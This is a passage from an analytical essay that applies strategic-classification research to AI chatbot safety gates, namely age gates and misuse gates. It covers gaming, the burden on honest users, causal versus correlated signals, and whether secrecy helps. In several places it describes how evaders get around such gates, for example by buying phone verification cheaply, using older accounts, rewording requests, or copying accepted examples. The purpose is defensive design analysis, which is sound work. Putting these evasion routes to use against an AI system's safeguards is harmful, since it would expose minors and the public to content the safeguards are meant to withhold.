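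The index covers four suppliers and includes only the price of passing the phone check on a new account, so a designer can't use it to find the price of an account with months of adult-looking history. It is more useful for judging what happens after a misuse gate closes an account. If phone verification is the only obstacle to opening another, a caught evader may pay as little as ten cents to return.

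### Why a signal that is easy to change should count for less

Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that giving less weight to signals that are easy to change worked better than dropping them. Dropping them made rules harder to game but also discarded useful information.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that the more a decision depends on a signal, the more people gain by changing it, and the less it then reveals about them. The signal becomes less informative because some people change it more than others. If everyone raised their score by one point, the designer could subtract the point. But if some raise it by three points and others leave it alone, a high score could belong to an adult or to a minor who is good at gaming the gate.

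A simplified version of their argument shows how much weight is too much. Suppose a designer wants to estimate a trait θ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Users show a signal θ + *wg*, where *w* is the weight the rule gives the signal and *g* is a user's gaming ability compared with the average. Let *g* also have variance 1 and be unrelated to θ. The designer's estimate is *w* times the signal, and its mean squared error is

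(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first term is the error from underusing real information, and the second is the error from gaming. Without gaming, the best weight would be 1. Gaming raises the error at that weight to 1, which is no better than ignoring the signal. The lowest possible error with gaming is about 0.29, at a weight of 0.59.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult. A designer who sets it there and then analyses the resulting data will find that 0.74 fits better. Switching to 0.74 reduces the error to 0.26, but only until users respond to the stronger incentive, and the error then rises to 0.37. If the designer keeps refitting the rule, it settles at a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32, which is higher than the error at 0.59.

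This is why Frankel and Kartik say that the designer must commit to underusing the data. In slides on the paper, they name Google's search results and Amazon's product rankings as settings where a designer can make this commitment. A company with an age gate could too, but its engineers would have to keep a rule that seems too cautious given their own latest data.

### One rule for uncertain costs

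These calculations assume that the designer knows how users will respond, which can be unrealistic. For example, fake accounts cost about 60 times more in Japan than in Russia, so a company with one worldwide rule faces very different evasion costs across countries. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's cautious approach is useful here because it guards against the worst plausible case.

Suppose the designer of the earlier age gate knows only that everyone's reach, the largest change in score they find worthwhile, is between 0.5 and 1.5. If the designer guesses 0.5 and sets the threshold at 1.5, but the true reach is 1.5, half of all minors pass and the average of the two error rates is 26%. With a threshold of 2, the average is at most 19% for any reach in that range. If letting in a minor is worse than blocking an adult, the safest threshold is higher than 2.

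Accuracy falls gradually in this example because users' scores are spread out. If most scores were just on either side of the line, a small mistake about users' reach could put nearly a whole group on the wrong side, which is the kind of collapse Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn about.

They also give efficient algorithms for finding the cautious rule, and show the value of a penalty called dual norm regularisation. For a rule that adds up weighted signals, this penalises the number of points a user can gain for a given outlay. When each signal has a fixed price per unit and the prices add up, that number depends only on the signal with the most weight for its price. A gate with nine expensive signals and one cheap, heavily weighted one is then about as easy to get past as a gate with only the cheap one.

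### What honest users pay

Raising the age gate's threshold from 1 to 2 undid the rise in false passes, but it affects adults differently. As before, suppose everyone has a reach of 1.

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors who pass | 50% | 16% |
| Adults who pass without effort | 84% | 50% |
| Adults who pass only by changing their signals | 14% | 34% |
| Adults who fail | 2% | 16% |
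| Adults who fail if no adult adapts | 16% | 50% |

At a threshold of 2, the gate's error rates are 16% for both minors and adults, the same as before anyone gamed it. But a third of adults now have to change their behaviour to be treated as adults, which the error rates don't measure. In a population of a million accounts, a tenth of them minors, the higher threshold stops 34,000 more minors, while 307,000 adults can no longer get access without effort. That is about nine adults for each additional minor stopped.

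Even this assumes that adults adapt as readily as minors, which they probably don't. Adults who don't know the gate exists won't change their evening habits to pass it. If only minors adapt, a threshold of 2 blocks half of all adults, and no other threshold restores the original accuracy. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best threshold is 1.5, which misclassifies 31% of each group. The correction in the previous section therefore worked only because adults were adapting to the gate too.

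Milli and colleagues call the price that honest users pay the social burden. For a rule *f*, it is the average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the lowest cost of getting accepted:

*B*(*f*) = E[ min<sub>*f*(*x*′)=1</sub> *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1 ].

Here *y* = 1 marks a user who deserves to pass, and *x*′ is any set of signals that the gate accepts. The measure also counts people who would give up because passing isn't worth it to them. In the age gate example, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the social burden from 0.08 to 0.40, on a scale where passing is worth 1.

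They prove that this trade-off is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. They assume that looking more deserving always takes more effort and that looking less deserving takes none. Every gate is then equivalent to a threshold on how likely a user is to deserve a pass. If nobody games the gate, the most accurate threshold is 50%. Gaming only adds to the people who pass, so a designer who wants to recover accuracy has to raise the threshold, and honest users below the new threshold then need more effort to pass.

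The threshold that is most accurate after gaming is therefore also the most burdensome one a designer could have reason to choose. Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should choose a threshold between this one and the one that ignores gaming. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, since users need time to learn how to game a new rule. A gradual increase seems sensible for an AI company's age gate, where being too lenient for a few weeks does limited harm, but it is harder to justify when a single false pass could be very dangerous.

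Their theorem covers changes to the threshold when the costs of changing signals stay the same. A company could still find a better signal, which could reduce both evasion and the burden on honest users.

### When adapting is harder for some people

An average burden can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues examine two reasons why one group of deserving users may bear a larger burden than another. One is that its members start with worse signals. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the score needed for a loan therefore widened the gap in how much creditworthy people in the two groups would have to do to qualify. The scores and repayments were real, but the study assumed how hard it is to raise a score by a point.

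A stricter age gate could first affect adults with new accounts or late-night habits, because they start closer to the threshold or below it. TechRadar suspected that ChatGPT's age gate misjudged these groups.

The other reason is that one group may find it harder to change its signals, even if both groups start out the same. If every change burdens one group κ times as much, the gap between the groups' burdens is κ − 1 times the burden of the better-placed group. With κ = 2, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 in the age gate example would widen the gap from 0.08 to 0.40.

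When gaming is easier for one group than another, some mistakes are also unavoidable wherever the threshold is set. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a designer who knows how hard gaming is for each group but has to use the same rule for everyone. Suppose that users with a true score of at least 1 deserve to pass, and that gaming can raise scores by up to 1 in the first group but only 0.5 in the second. A threshold of 2 is right for the first group but excludes members of the second whose true scores are between 1 and 1.5. A threshold of 1.5 is right for the second group but admits undeserving members of the first whose true scores are between 0.5 and 1. Any threshold in between causes some of both mistakes, which always favour the group that finds gaming easier.

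Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's changes can reduce these mistakes but can also leave both groups worse off. Suppose the designer has chosen the threshold of 1.5, and a subsidy then halves the second group's costs. Both groups now have a reach of 1, so the designer can raise the threshold to 2 and classify everyone correctly.

Before the subsidy, a member of the subsidised group with a score of 1.2 had to gain 0.3 points at a cost of 2 per point, or 0.6 in total. Now they have to gain 0.8 points at a cost of 1 per point, or 0.8 in total, because the designer responded to the subsidy by requiring a higher score. Deserving members of the other group also face higher costs, and its undeserving members no longer get in. Only the designer benefits, since all its decisions are now correct. Hu and colleagues found that in many cases of this kind everyone, including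 the designer, would have preferred that nobody could change their signals.

The result depends on what is subsidized. Hu and colleagues model a subsidy for manipulation, which improves only a person's signals. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy for genuine improvement that leaves the cost of manipulation unchanged, and finds that a large enough subsidy narrows the gap between groups. An age gate has no exact equivalent, because nobody can become an adult sooner. The closest would be to make it easier for adults to show their age without making it easier for minors to pass as adults.

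### What a good signal looks like

A good signal takes honest users much less money or effort to show than passing the gate is worth to them, and takes evaders more than passing is worth to them. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence's work on job markets in the 1970s. Björkegren and colleagues conclude from it that a signal can be worth using even though people manipulate it. If the signal is easy to change for people who should pass and hard to change for people who shouldn't, their manipulation helps to tell the two groups apart.

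Designers therefore need to know the cost of changing a signal for qualified and unqualified people separately, not just the average. A university entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars may discourage some unqualified people, but it also charges every qualified one, and Milli and colleagues suggest dropping such a test if it adds little accuracy. Phone verification takes an honest user with a phone only a few seconds, but an evader in Britain can buy it for about 10 cents. An identity document is a better check of age, though honest adults give up some privacy by showing it.

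Some signals are easy for one honest user to provide and hard for another. A customer of three years can easily show a long account history. A minor who wants one has to wait, but an adult who signed up yesterday has to wait just as long.

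## Signals that are part of the harm and signals that only accompany it

In the examples so far, users changed their signals while the fact behind them stayed the same. A fifteen-year-old who keeps adult hours is still fifteen. But sometimes satisfying a rule also changes the outcome the rule predicts. A borrower who pays off old debts to raise their credit score also becomes more likely to repay the next loan. If a designer can find signals like this, users who learn the rule do less damage, because the change that gets them past the gate also makes them people who should pass.

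### Causal and correlated features

A causal feature helps bring about the outcome a classifier predicts, so changing the feature changes the outcome. Debt is a causal feature for loan repayment, since someone who owes less has more money left for the next instalment. Other features are only correlated with the outcome, so people can change them without changing it. A borrower's brand of phone may predict repayment, for example, but only because richer people buy more expensive phones.

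*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses this difference to separate evasion from improvement. In its example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and contributors tend to be better engineers. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired also become better engineers. If the link exists only because skilled engineers are more likely to contribute, the extra contributions make these applicants look better to the company without improving their skills. The company's data on past applicants could be identical in both cases.

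They define the improvement that a rule *f* encourages as

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after users respond to *f*] − E[*Y*],

where *Y* is the quality the designer cares about. If *I*(*f*) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Since this is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even though some people game it.

A rule can also encourage improvement without using any causal features. An exam score is an effect of a student's knowledge, and the student can raise it by studying or by cheating. If studying is easier, rewarding high scores leads students to learn more. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which changing a cause and its visible effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone. So whether a rule leads to evasion depends on both what causes what and how much effort it takes to change each signal.

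### Learning which features are causal

A company usually can't identify the causal features from its records alone. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out which variables cause which. Suppose a designer knows which variables are directly linked, but not the direction of influence, and has a method that finds a rule encouraging improvement whenever one exists. For each linked pair, the designer treats one variable as the outcome and supposes that people can freely change only the other. If the method finds such a rule, the variable that people can change is the cause; otherwise, it is the effect. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

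The designer therefore needs causal knowledge, which could come from an experiment or an understanding of the subject, for example. Milli and colleagues' theorem on social burden assumes that looking more deserving always takes more effort. Miller and colleagues show that specifying a measure of effort that satisfies this assumption also requires causal knowledge.

Users' responses to a rule can help show which signals affect the outcome and which only accompany it, as Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*. Suppose a university finds that good school grades and parents who drove an expensive car to the visit day both predict success. If its admissions rule rewards grades, applicants study more and do better at university, which confirms that grades matter. If the rule rewards cars, families rent expensive ones,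 the link between cars and success weakens, and the next version of the rule gives cars less weight.

In a simple case, two features are always equal in the original data and only the first affects the outcome. A rule that gives them weights of α and 1 − α fits the data perfectly for any α. Once users raise the second feature by *d*, the prediction is too high by (1 − α)*d*, and the designer can see the error. Bechavod and colleagues prove that a designer who keeps refitting a rule to such data will find the true weights of the features that users change. The weights of features that nobody changes remain unknown, and plain refitting can keep rewarding the same feature forever. Their method therefore puts a large weight on features nobody has changed yet, to give users a reason to change them.

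This would be hard to copy in a safety gate. Bechavod and colleagues assume that the designer sees each person's true outcome after the change, but a chatbot company seldom finds out what a user did with an answer. They also assume that people make real investments, like studying, and note that deceit, like cheating on an exam, would not help the designer learn. A misuse gate that gave an untested signal a large weight might also let dangerous requests through during the experiment.

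### Two ways in which users change the data

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) study how each kind of feature affects accuracy, leaving aside whether improvement is desirable. When a classifier uses only correlated features, users' responses change both how common each set of signals is and how likely the people who show it are to deserve a pass.

Suppose the age gate from earlier sections screens as many minors as adults, so that an account with a score of exactly 1 is initially equally likely to belong to either. When users respond to a threshold of 1, everyone who scored between 0 and 1 moves up to 1. That group includes 34% of minors and 14% of adults, so an account that now shows a score of 1 belongs to a minor 72% of the time. Collecting more accounts with that score won't help separate the two groups, because their signals are now the same. A designer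 who knows the original scores and how users respond can still calculate the new odds.

If the classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of any causes the designer can't see, the second change disappears. A borrower who has paid off a debt is then as likely to repay a new loan as one who never had the debt. Only the mix of people changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Covariate shift is easier to handle, but users may move to combinations of features that were rare in the training data, where the classifier's predictions rest on few examples.

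*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about all features. In its model, people who acquire better features also gain the chances of a good outcome that go with them. When there is only one feature, the best threshold lies between the one that ignores users' responses and the stricter one that treats every response as gaming. A designer who assumes that everyone is gaming will therefore tend to be too strict if some people are improving.

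Most classifiers use causal and correlated features together. Horowitz and Rosenfeld built one that predicts how users will change their features and how their outcomes will change as a result. They tested it on card-fraud data and the spam data that Hardt and colleagues used.

| | Accuracy on fraud data | Accuracy on spam data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores users' responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Expects gaming only | 78.4% | 84.0% |
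| Expects gaming and changed outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

On the fraud data, much of the gain came from encouraging changes that turned bad outcomes into good ones, which happened in about 12% of cases. But users' average welfare, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.48, compared with 0.25 under the classifier that didn't account for their responses. For the spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one feature helpful in moderation and harmful in excess. The classifier built to handle only gaming by users led them to change that feature too much, which turned 7.2% of cases from good to bad.

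The features in these tests were real, but the researchers decided which ones were causal and simulated the users' responses and the new outcomes. The tests therefore support the method only if users and outcomes behave roughly as assumed. Accuracy fell slowly when Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately mislabelled some features but fast when they discarded the same features, which is useful to know for a designer who isn't sure which features are causal.

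### When a causal rule makes no mistakes

Discarding correlated features can still be the right choice in some conditions, which Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Their causal graph is

*X*<sub>c</sub> → *Y* ← *U* → *X*<sub>s</sub>.

The causal features, *X*<sub>c</sub>, affect the outcome, *Y*. So does *U*, a factor the designer can't observe. *U* also affects the correlated features, *X*<sub>s</sub>, which the paper calls spurious. In a lending example, income affects repayment. Education predicts repayment only because social background affects both. If applicants get an extra certificate just to qualify for a loan, their background stays the same, and education becomes a weaker clue to it.

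Some applicants have such high incomes that they would repay whatever their background, and some have such low incomes that they would default whatever their background. Between them is an ambiguous region, where the outcome depends on *U*. Góis and colleagues prove that a rule using only causal features can make no mistakes at all after users respond, if these conditions hold:

- *X*<sub>c</sub> and *U* together determine the outcome, with nothing left to chance.
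- The outcome depends on a score that changes smoothly with the causal features, and moving these features in the right direction never lowers it, whatever the value of *U*.
- Everyone in the ambiguous region can reach a point where a good outcome is certain by making a change of limited size.
- The cost of a change is its distance, by a standard mathematical measure, and users are willing to go far enough to cross the region at its widest.

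The rule puts its threshold at the top of the ambiguous region. Everyone in the region then moves up to the threshold, where a good outcome is certain. People below the region either stay where they are and are correctly rejected, or move all the way up and deserve to pass. This result still holds if users become willing to move even further, whereas in the age gate example that always meant more false passes at a given threshold.

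Góis and colleagues consider a case in which *X*<sub>c</sub> is spread evenly between −1 and 1, *U* is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the outcome is good if *X*<sub>c</sub> + 0.5*U* is at least 0. The correlated feature is on average 1 higher when *U* is 1. The ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0, so the causal rule accepts everyone whose *X*<sub>c</sub> is at least 0. If nobody responded, this rule would wrongly reject the 12.5% of people who are in the ambiguous region and have *U* = 1.

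Now suppose users will move by up to 0.5 to pass. Everyone in the ambiguous region moves to 0, and the causal rule accepts 75% of people with no mistakes. The linear rule that was most accurate before anyone responded also uses the correlated feature. After users respond, it accepts 87% of people, and 16% of the whole population are false passes.

The correlated feature can be worth using when users are less willing to move. In this example, the best linear rule gives it some weight when users' reach is between 0.2 and a third. Above a third, the best rule switches abruptly to the purely causal one, although the theorem guarantees this only from 0.5 upwards. Ignoring correlated signals may therefore reduce accuracy when most evaders are casual and improve it when they are determined.

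An error-free rule can still burden people. In the example, 25% of people move, and half of them would have had a good outcome anyway. Their effort gets them accepted but doesn't improve their outcome.

Góis and colleagues argue that users can still be better off under the causal rule, because it prevents some of them from getting a pass they would regret. A borrower who games a mortgage rule, for example, may later default and lose the house. In their example, where passing is worth 0.5, users on average prefer the causal rule if a false pass later harms the person who got it by more than about 0.43. This argument applies poorly to safety gates, because much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, and a teenager who wants the adult version of a chatbot may not expect to regret getting it.

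### What a designer loses by ignoring correlated features

The guarantee of zero mistakes disappears if chance also affects the outcome. Góis and colleagues then divide a classifier's expected loss after users respond into three parts:

loss = missing information + transfer error + unavoidable randomness.

Missing information is how much better the classifier could have predicted if it had observed *U*. Transfer error comes from relying on links that held in the old data but changed when users responded. The best classifier that uses only causal features has no transfer error, because the effect of those features on the outcome stays the same. It loses the information about *U* that the correlated features provide, but this loss has an upper limit that depends on how uncertain *U* is.

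A classifier that uses all features keeps some of those clues, but its transfer error, measured by cross-entropy loss, has no upper limit. The error grows when correlated features are easy to change and when the classifier requires near-certainty before letting anyone pass. Cross-entropy loss penalises confident wrong predictions very heavily, so it can grow without limit even though the share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100%. The theorem doesn't imply that every gate using correlated signals will fail badly.

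Góis and colleagues checked these results on artificial data with one causal and one correlated feature. For each level of users' reach, they tried many linear rules on datasets of 20,000 people and kept the one that made the fewest mistakes after users responded. As reach increased, the best rule gave the correlated feature less and less weight, and eventually none. They also trained rules for one level of reach and tested them on users willing to go further. The rules restricted to the causal feature stayed accurate, while those using both features got worse.

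Another simulation varied how hard each feature was to change. When the correlated feature was much easier to change than the causal one, the classifier that used both features did much worse than the one that used only the causal feature. When the causal feature was much easier to change, the classifier that used both did slightly better. The main patterns also appeared when Góis and colleagues took incomes and ages from a real credit dataset, but they still had to simulate the outcomes, the responses and *U*. The experiments are a good check on the mathematics, but they don't test how people behave.

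Correlated features can improve predictions of real outcomes, which is a reason not to discard them by default. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) trained classifiers on one population and tested them on another, across 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, classifiers that used all available features were more accurate in both populations than those restricted to causal features.

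*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many of the non-causal features had stable links to the outcome, so a classifier that used them was bound to do better. It adds that several supposedly causal features had unstable links. Neither work is about people who change their features to pass. Together with the simulations, they suggest that a correlated signal is worth using as long as its link to the outcome holds, and that the signals to worry about are those that evaders have a reason to change and can easily change.

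### An age gate has no improvement to reward

Being fifteen leads a person to keep school hours and ask about homework, but no behaviour causes a person's age. In the terms of Góis and colleagues, ChatGPT's age gate has correlated features but no causal ones, so a rule restricted to causal features would have to treat every account the same. Their theorem doesn't apply directly, because a minor in the ambiguous region can't leave it by becoming an adult sooner.

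Under Miller and colleagues' definition, *I*(*f*) is zero for every possible age gate, so no age gate can encourage improvement. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that a problem with only correlated features reduces to ordinary strategic classification. Everything in the earlier sections about thresholds, costs and burdens therefore applies to age gates. The milder threshold that Shrivastava and colleagues recommend does not apply, because a minor can't become an adult by imitating adult behaviour.

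A company may still be able to rely less on guessing users' ages. Much of the risk to teenagers comes from particular content, such as sexual roleplay, that users get only by asking for it. A chatbot could withhold this content from everyone who hasn't verified their age, and ask for verification only when someone requests it. A minor who avoided the check by not asking would also go without the content. Adults who never requested it wouldn't have to verify their age, but all those who did would, including those a behavioural gate would have let through. This approach also can't replace protections that must apply throughout a conversation, such as ChatGPT's rule against implying to teenagers that it has feelings.

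### In a misuse gate, the request can be part of the harm

None of these papers tested a misuse gate in an AI product, so this paragraph extends their theory to one. In a misuse gate, the outcome is whether an answer leads to harm. The help a user asks for is a causal feature, because more complete dangerous instructions make harm more likely. The user's purpose (*U*) also affects the outcome, but the company can't see it. A new account is a correlated feature. Misusers may have new accounts more often than other people, perhaps because the company closed their old ones, but having a new account doesn't itself cause harm.

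A poisoner who leaves the dangerous part out of a request may get past the gate, but the answer is of little use for poisoning anyone. This counts as improvement under Miller and colleagues' definition because the outcome the gate is meant to prevent has become less likely, even if the poisoner's intentions are as bad as before. A poisoner who gets past an account-age rule by using an older account still gets all of the help.

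The size of this advantage depends on what the classifier measures. Its input is text, and if someone can get the same help with different words, the wording is only correlated with the harm. A gate based on wording can still encourage improvement, but only if disguising a request is harder or less useful than giving up its dangerous part, as with the exam that students find easier to study for than to cheat in. A classifier that assesses what an answer would enable someone to do is closer to the cause than one that detects suspicious phrases.

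Poor measurement also makes a classifier rely on correlated features. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) examines a linear predictor whose causal and non-causal features have a common source. On average, the predictor gives the non-causal features no weight if it observes the causal ones exactly, but some weight if it observes them with errors, because the non-causal features then supply some of the missing information. A misuse gate that often misreads requests will probably learn to rely on signals like account age for the same reason. Reducing those misreadings would then make the gate both more accurate and harder to evade.

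The ambiguous region in a misuse gate consists of requests whose danger depends on who is asking. For example, a nurse and a poisoner might both ask what dose of a drug is dangerous. Under the theorem's perfect rule, the gate would refuse all such requests until users changed them into something harmless regardless of who asked. The nurse's request would count as a correct pass once it no longer asked about the dangerous dose, even if that was what the nurse needed to know.

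*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) makes the related point that changing a causal feature can be undesirable even when the change isn't gaming. A worried parent who stops asking which household products are poisonous has changed a causal feature, but the child may be less safe as a result. A company that relies on the theorem would therefore need to measure both how many honest users pass the gate and how much useful help they give up.

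The theory also assumes that users value passing equally, whatever they ask for, which is plainly false here. A poisoner gains little from a harmless answer and may not bother to change the request, but no harm gets through because the original request stays blocked. In Góis and colleagues' worked example, too, the causal rule's only mistakes are false blocks, which happen when users are unwilling to change enough. A misuse gate built on the same principle would err only by blocking honest users with ambiguous requests.

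### Adding a signal that misusers can shed

An invented example shows how a correlated signal can help a misuse gate, and what happens when misusers learn about it. Suppose there are 100 misusers and 900 honest users. Signal A comes from the help a user requests, and signal B is a new account. One version of the gate blocks only users who trigger A, and the other blocks users who trigger either signal. Assume misusers can't avoid A without giving up the help they want.

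| | Misusers caught | False passes | Honest users blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70 | 30 | 18 | 80% |
| A or B, before misusers learn B | 90 | 10 | 54 | 63% |
| A or B, after misusers learn B | 70 | 30 | 54 | 56% |

At first, adding B to A catches 20 more misusers and blocks 36 more honest users. If the company tests the gate on data from this period and cares mainly about catching misusers, B looks like a clear success. Once misusers learn to avoid new accounts, B catches nobody whom A would have missed, but it still blocks the 36 honest users, who don't know about the rule.

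Adding B is worthwhile only if a false pass is bad enough compared with a false block. Before anyone learns about B, a false pass has to be at least 36/20, or 1.8, times as bad. If a share *s* of the 20 misusers has learned to avoid B, the figure rises to

1.8 / (1 − *s*).

It is 3.6 when half of them have learned and 18 when nine in ten have. In a gate against very serious harm, a single false pass could easily be thousands of times as bad as a false block. If all misusers were equally dangerous, that could justify keeping B until almost everyone has learned to avoid it. But organised misusers are likely to learn first, and if they also cause the most serious harm, the people B still catches may be the least dangerous.

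Among a million users, 100 of them misusers (the base rate used earlier for a misuse gate), B would at first block about 40,000 additional honest users, or 2,000 for each additional misuser it caught.

The example is unusually favorable to signal A. If 30 of the 70 misusers A catches could disguise their requests and still get the same help, A alone would catch only 40 once they learned how. B could then be useful again if some of those 30 had new accounts and had not learned to avoid triggering B.

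The company could also use B for something milder than a block, such as choosing which requests get a second, slower review. Honest newcomers would then wait a little longer for some answers instead of going without them. Each would stop triggering B as their account aged, but new honest users would keep arriving and triggering it.

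## How users learn the signals, and whether secrecy helps

A signal that misusers can avoid showing works until they learn that the gate uses it. The company only partly controls how fast that happens. It chooses what to publish, but people also learn from the gate's decisions, and the company can't stop them from sharing what they learn.

### How a rule becomes known

Some of the knowledge comes from the company itself. OpenAI's help page, for example, names the age gate's signals but not their weights.

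Users learn more from the gate's own decisions. Hardt and colleagues warned in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy is not a robust defence, because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its outcomes. Each pass or block lets a user eliminate some of the rules the gate might be using, so a gate that decides often is easier to learn. One teenager can learn very little from ChatGPT's age gate because it decides slowly, whereas a misuse gate may react to every message.

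People also learn from each other. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company with a secret formula. A crowdsourced project asked the public to donate their data so it could reconstruct the formula. Online communities that want to avoid moderation similarly share coded language.

The researchers also simulated how many examples a person would need to learn a rule. They used 20,222 loan requests from the American lending site Prosper to train a rule with six features, such as available credit and length of credit history. Simulated applicants then had to infer the rule from past requests and their results. With 128 examples each, some applicants changed their details in the right direction and others almost at random. With 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many still fell short of the threshold. A business that sells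 access might collect a thousand decisions about other people's accounts, though a teenager would not.

### People respond to what they believe

Users don't need to know a rule to respond to it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour because of what they believe about an algorithm, even when the algorithm stays the same. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online, keeping 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player picked the songs at random, regardless of what the listener did.

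At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave the rest no new information.

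People told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations also added 3.6 ratings, 3 quick skips and about 7 other clicks per person.

The most informative result comes from the listening-time group, whose members rated about three fewer songs than people who got no new information, even though nobody had mentioned ratings to them. They had apparently assumed from other music services that ratings count, and rated less once they believed that something else counted more. The drop is unlikely to reflect participants just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that people come to a new gate with beliefs about how it works.

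Participants over 35 changed their behaviour too. In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents described doing similar things on real platforms, such as ignoring a song they liked to avoid getting too many like it. That figure is rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to sort the answers, and its results varied widely between runs.

The experiment is good evidence that telling users about a signal in a single sentence can change the signal. But the participants mostly wanted the algorithm to understand them, so they weren't evading anything. Clicking a button also took almost no effort, and they didn't have to discover the rule themselves. The result implies that honest users may also change their behavior when a company names the signals its safety gate uses, so a shift in the data after an announcement doesn't prove evasion.

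### Copying people who passed

Someone who knows nothing about a gate's rule can still imitate a person it accepted. Most theory assumes that each user works out a response alone. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead models users who can see some accepted people similar to themselves. Each user picks the person most worth copying and makes their own signals close to that person's. A user who can't see any accepted people changes nothing.

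Copying accepted examples works because the gates in the model are meant to treat similar people alike, which is usually desirable. The more consistent a gate is, the more users can learn from one accepted example about what else it will accept. In simulations, copying helped more rejected people gain acceptance than responding independently did, and its advantage grew as the rule treated a wider range of people as similar.

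Lv and colleagues also tested classifiers on seven datasets, including credit, spam and phishing data. Classifiers trained on the assumption that users act independently typically lost 2% to 4% of their accuracy when users copied each other. Training on simulated copying recovered accuracy. All the copying in these tests was simulated, however, and the results depend on how many accepted people each user can see. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so people trying to get past a misuse gate see fewer successful examples than applicants to a university that admits pupils from the same school every year. Users who post successful requests online reduce that advantage.

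### The price of opacity

The argument for secrecy is that people are less effective at gaming a rule they don't know. The Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues supports this, but it doesn't show how long secrecy would help against people who keep trying and share what they learn.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* makes the case against secrecy. It imagines a company that designs its rule for fully informed users and then hides it, hoping to be protected twice over. If *f* is the company's rule and *f̂* is what users think the rule is, the price of opacity is

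err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

The first term is the company's error rate when users respond to their mistaken idea of the rule, and the second is its error rate when they know the real one. A positive price means the company would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

The age gate from earlier sections shows how this can happen. Its threshold is 2 because the designer expects everyone to raise their score by up to 1 if that gets them in. Suppose users have to guess the threshold.

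| Where users think the threshold is | Minors who pass | Adults who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 16% | 16% |
| 2.2 | 12% | 21% |
| 1.8 | 2% | 50% |

If users guess that the threshold is 2.2, a few people who could have succeeded give up. If they guess 1.8, everyone who adapts stops just below the real threshold and fails. With equal numbers of minors and adults, guessing 1.8 raises the overall error rate by about 10 percentage points. If only a tenth of users are minors, the rise is 29 points.

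In the model, hiding a given rule can only turn passes into blocks, because someone who knows the rule already passes whenever passing is worth the effort. Some of the people who lose their pass didn't deserve it, and blocking them corrects a mistake. But the company can't correct more mistakes than the public rule made. Hiding the rule is therefore certain to increase the error rate if the share of people who lose a pass is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

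The researchers measured the price in simulations. With a single score, it stayed at about 30 percentage points even when users' guesses were almost perfect, because falling just short has the same result as falling far short. On the Prosper data, it was about 9 points when applicants had few examples and still about 4 when they had 4,096. In another of their simulations, the price was negative.

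When examples were scarce, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under a public rule failed under the hidden one. A hidden rule also favours people with well-informed friends. The simulation used Prosper's real social network to decide whose results each person could see. One applicant would have got a loan with her real details, but nearly all her contacts had been rejected. She drew the wrong conclusion from their results, changed her details and lost the loan.

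How far this applies to a safety gate depends on whether honest users adapt. If only minors adapt to an age gate, as seems likely, then everyone who fails because they don't know the weights is someone the gate should block. Keeping the weights secret is then sensible, because it can't increase the gate's errors. Honest users of a misuse gate often do adapt, as when a nurse rewords a question after a refusal. They can fall just short, like the applicants in the simulation, so the argument against secrecy is stronger for misuse gates.

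The definition also counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a company hid the age gate's rule and its users all guessed 1.8, it would let in far fewer minors. With a tenth of accounts belonging to minors, this would be an improvement only if a false pass were at least 23 times as bad as a false block. The company could get the same pass rates by publishing a threshold of 3, so in this case secrecy has no advantage over publishing a stricter rule.

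### Users who remember old rules

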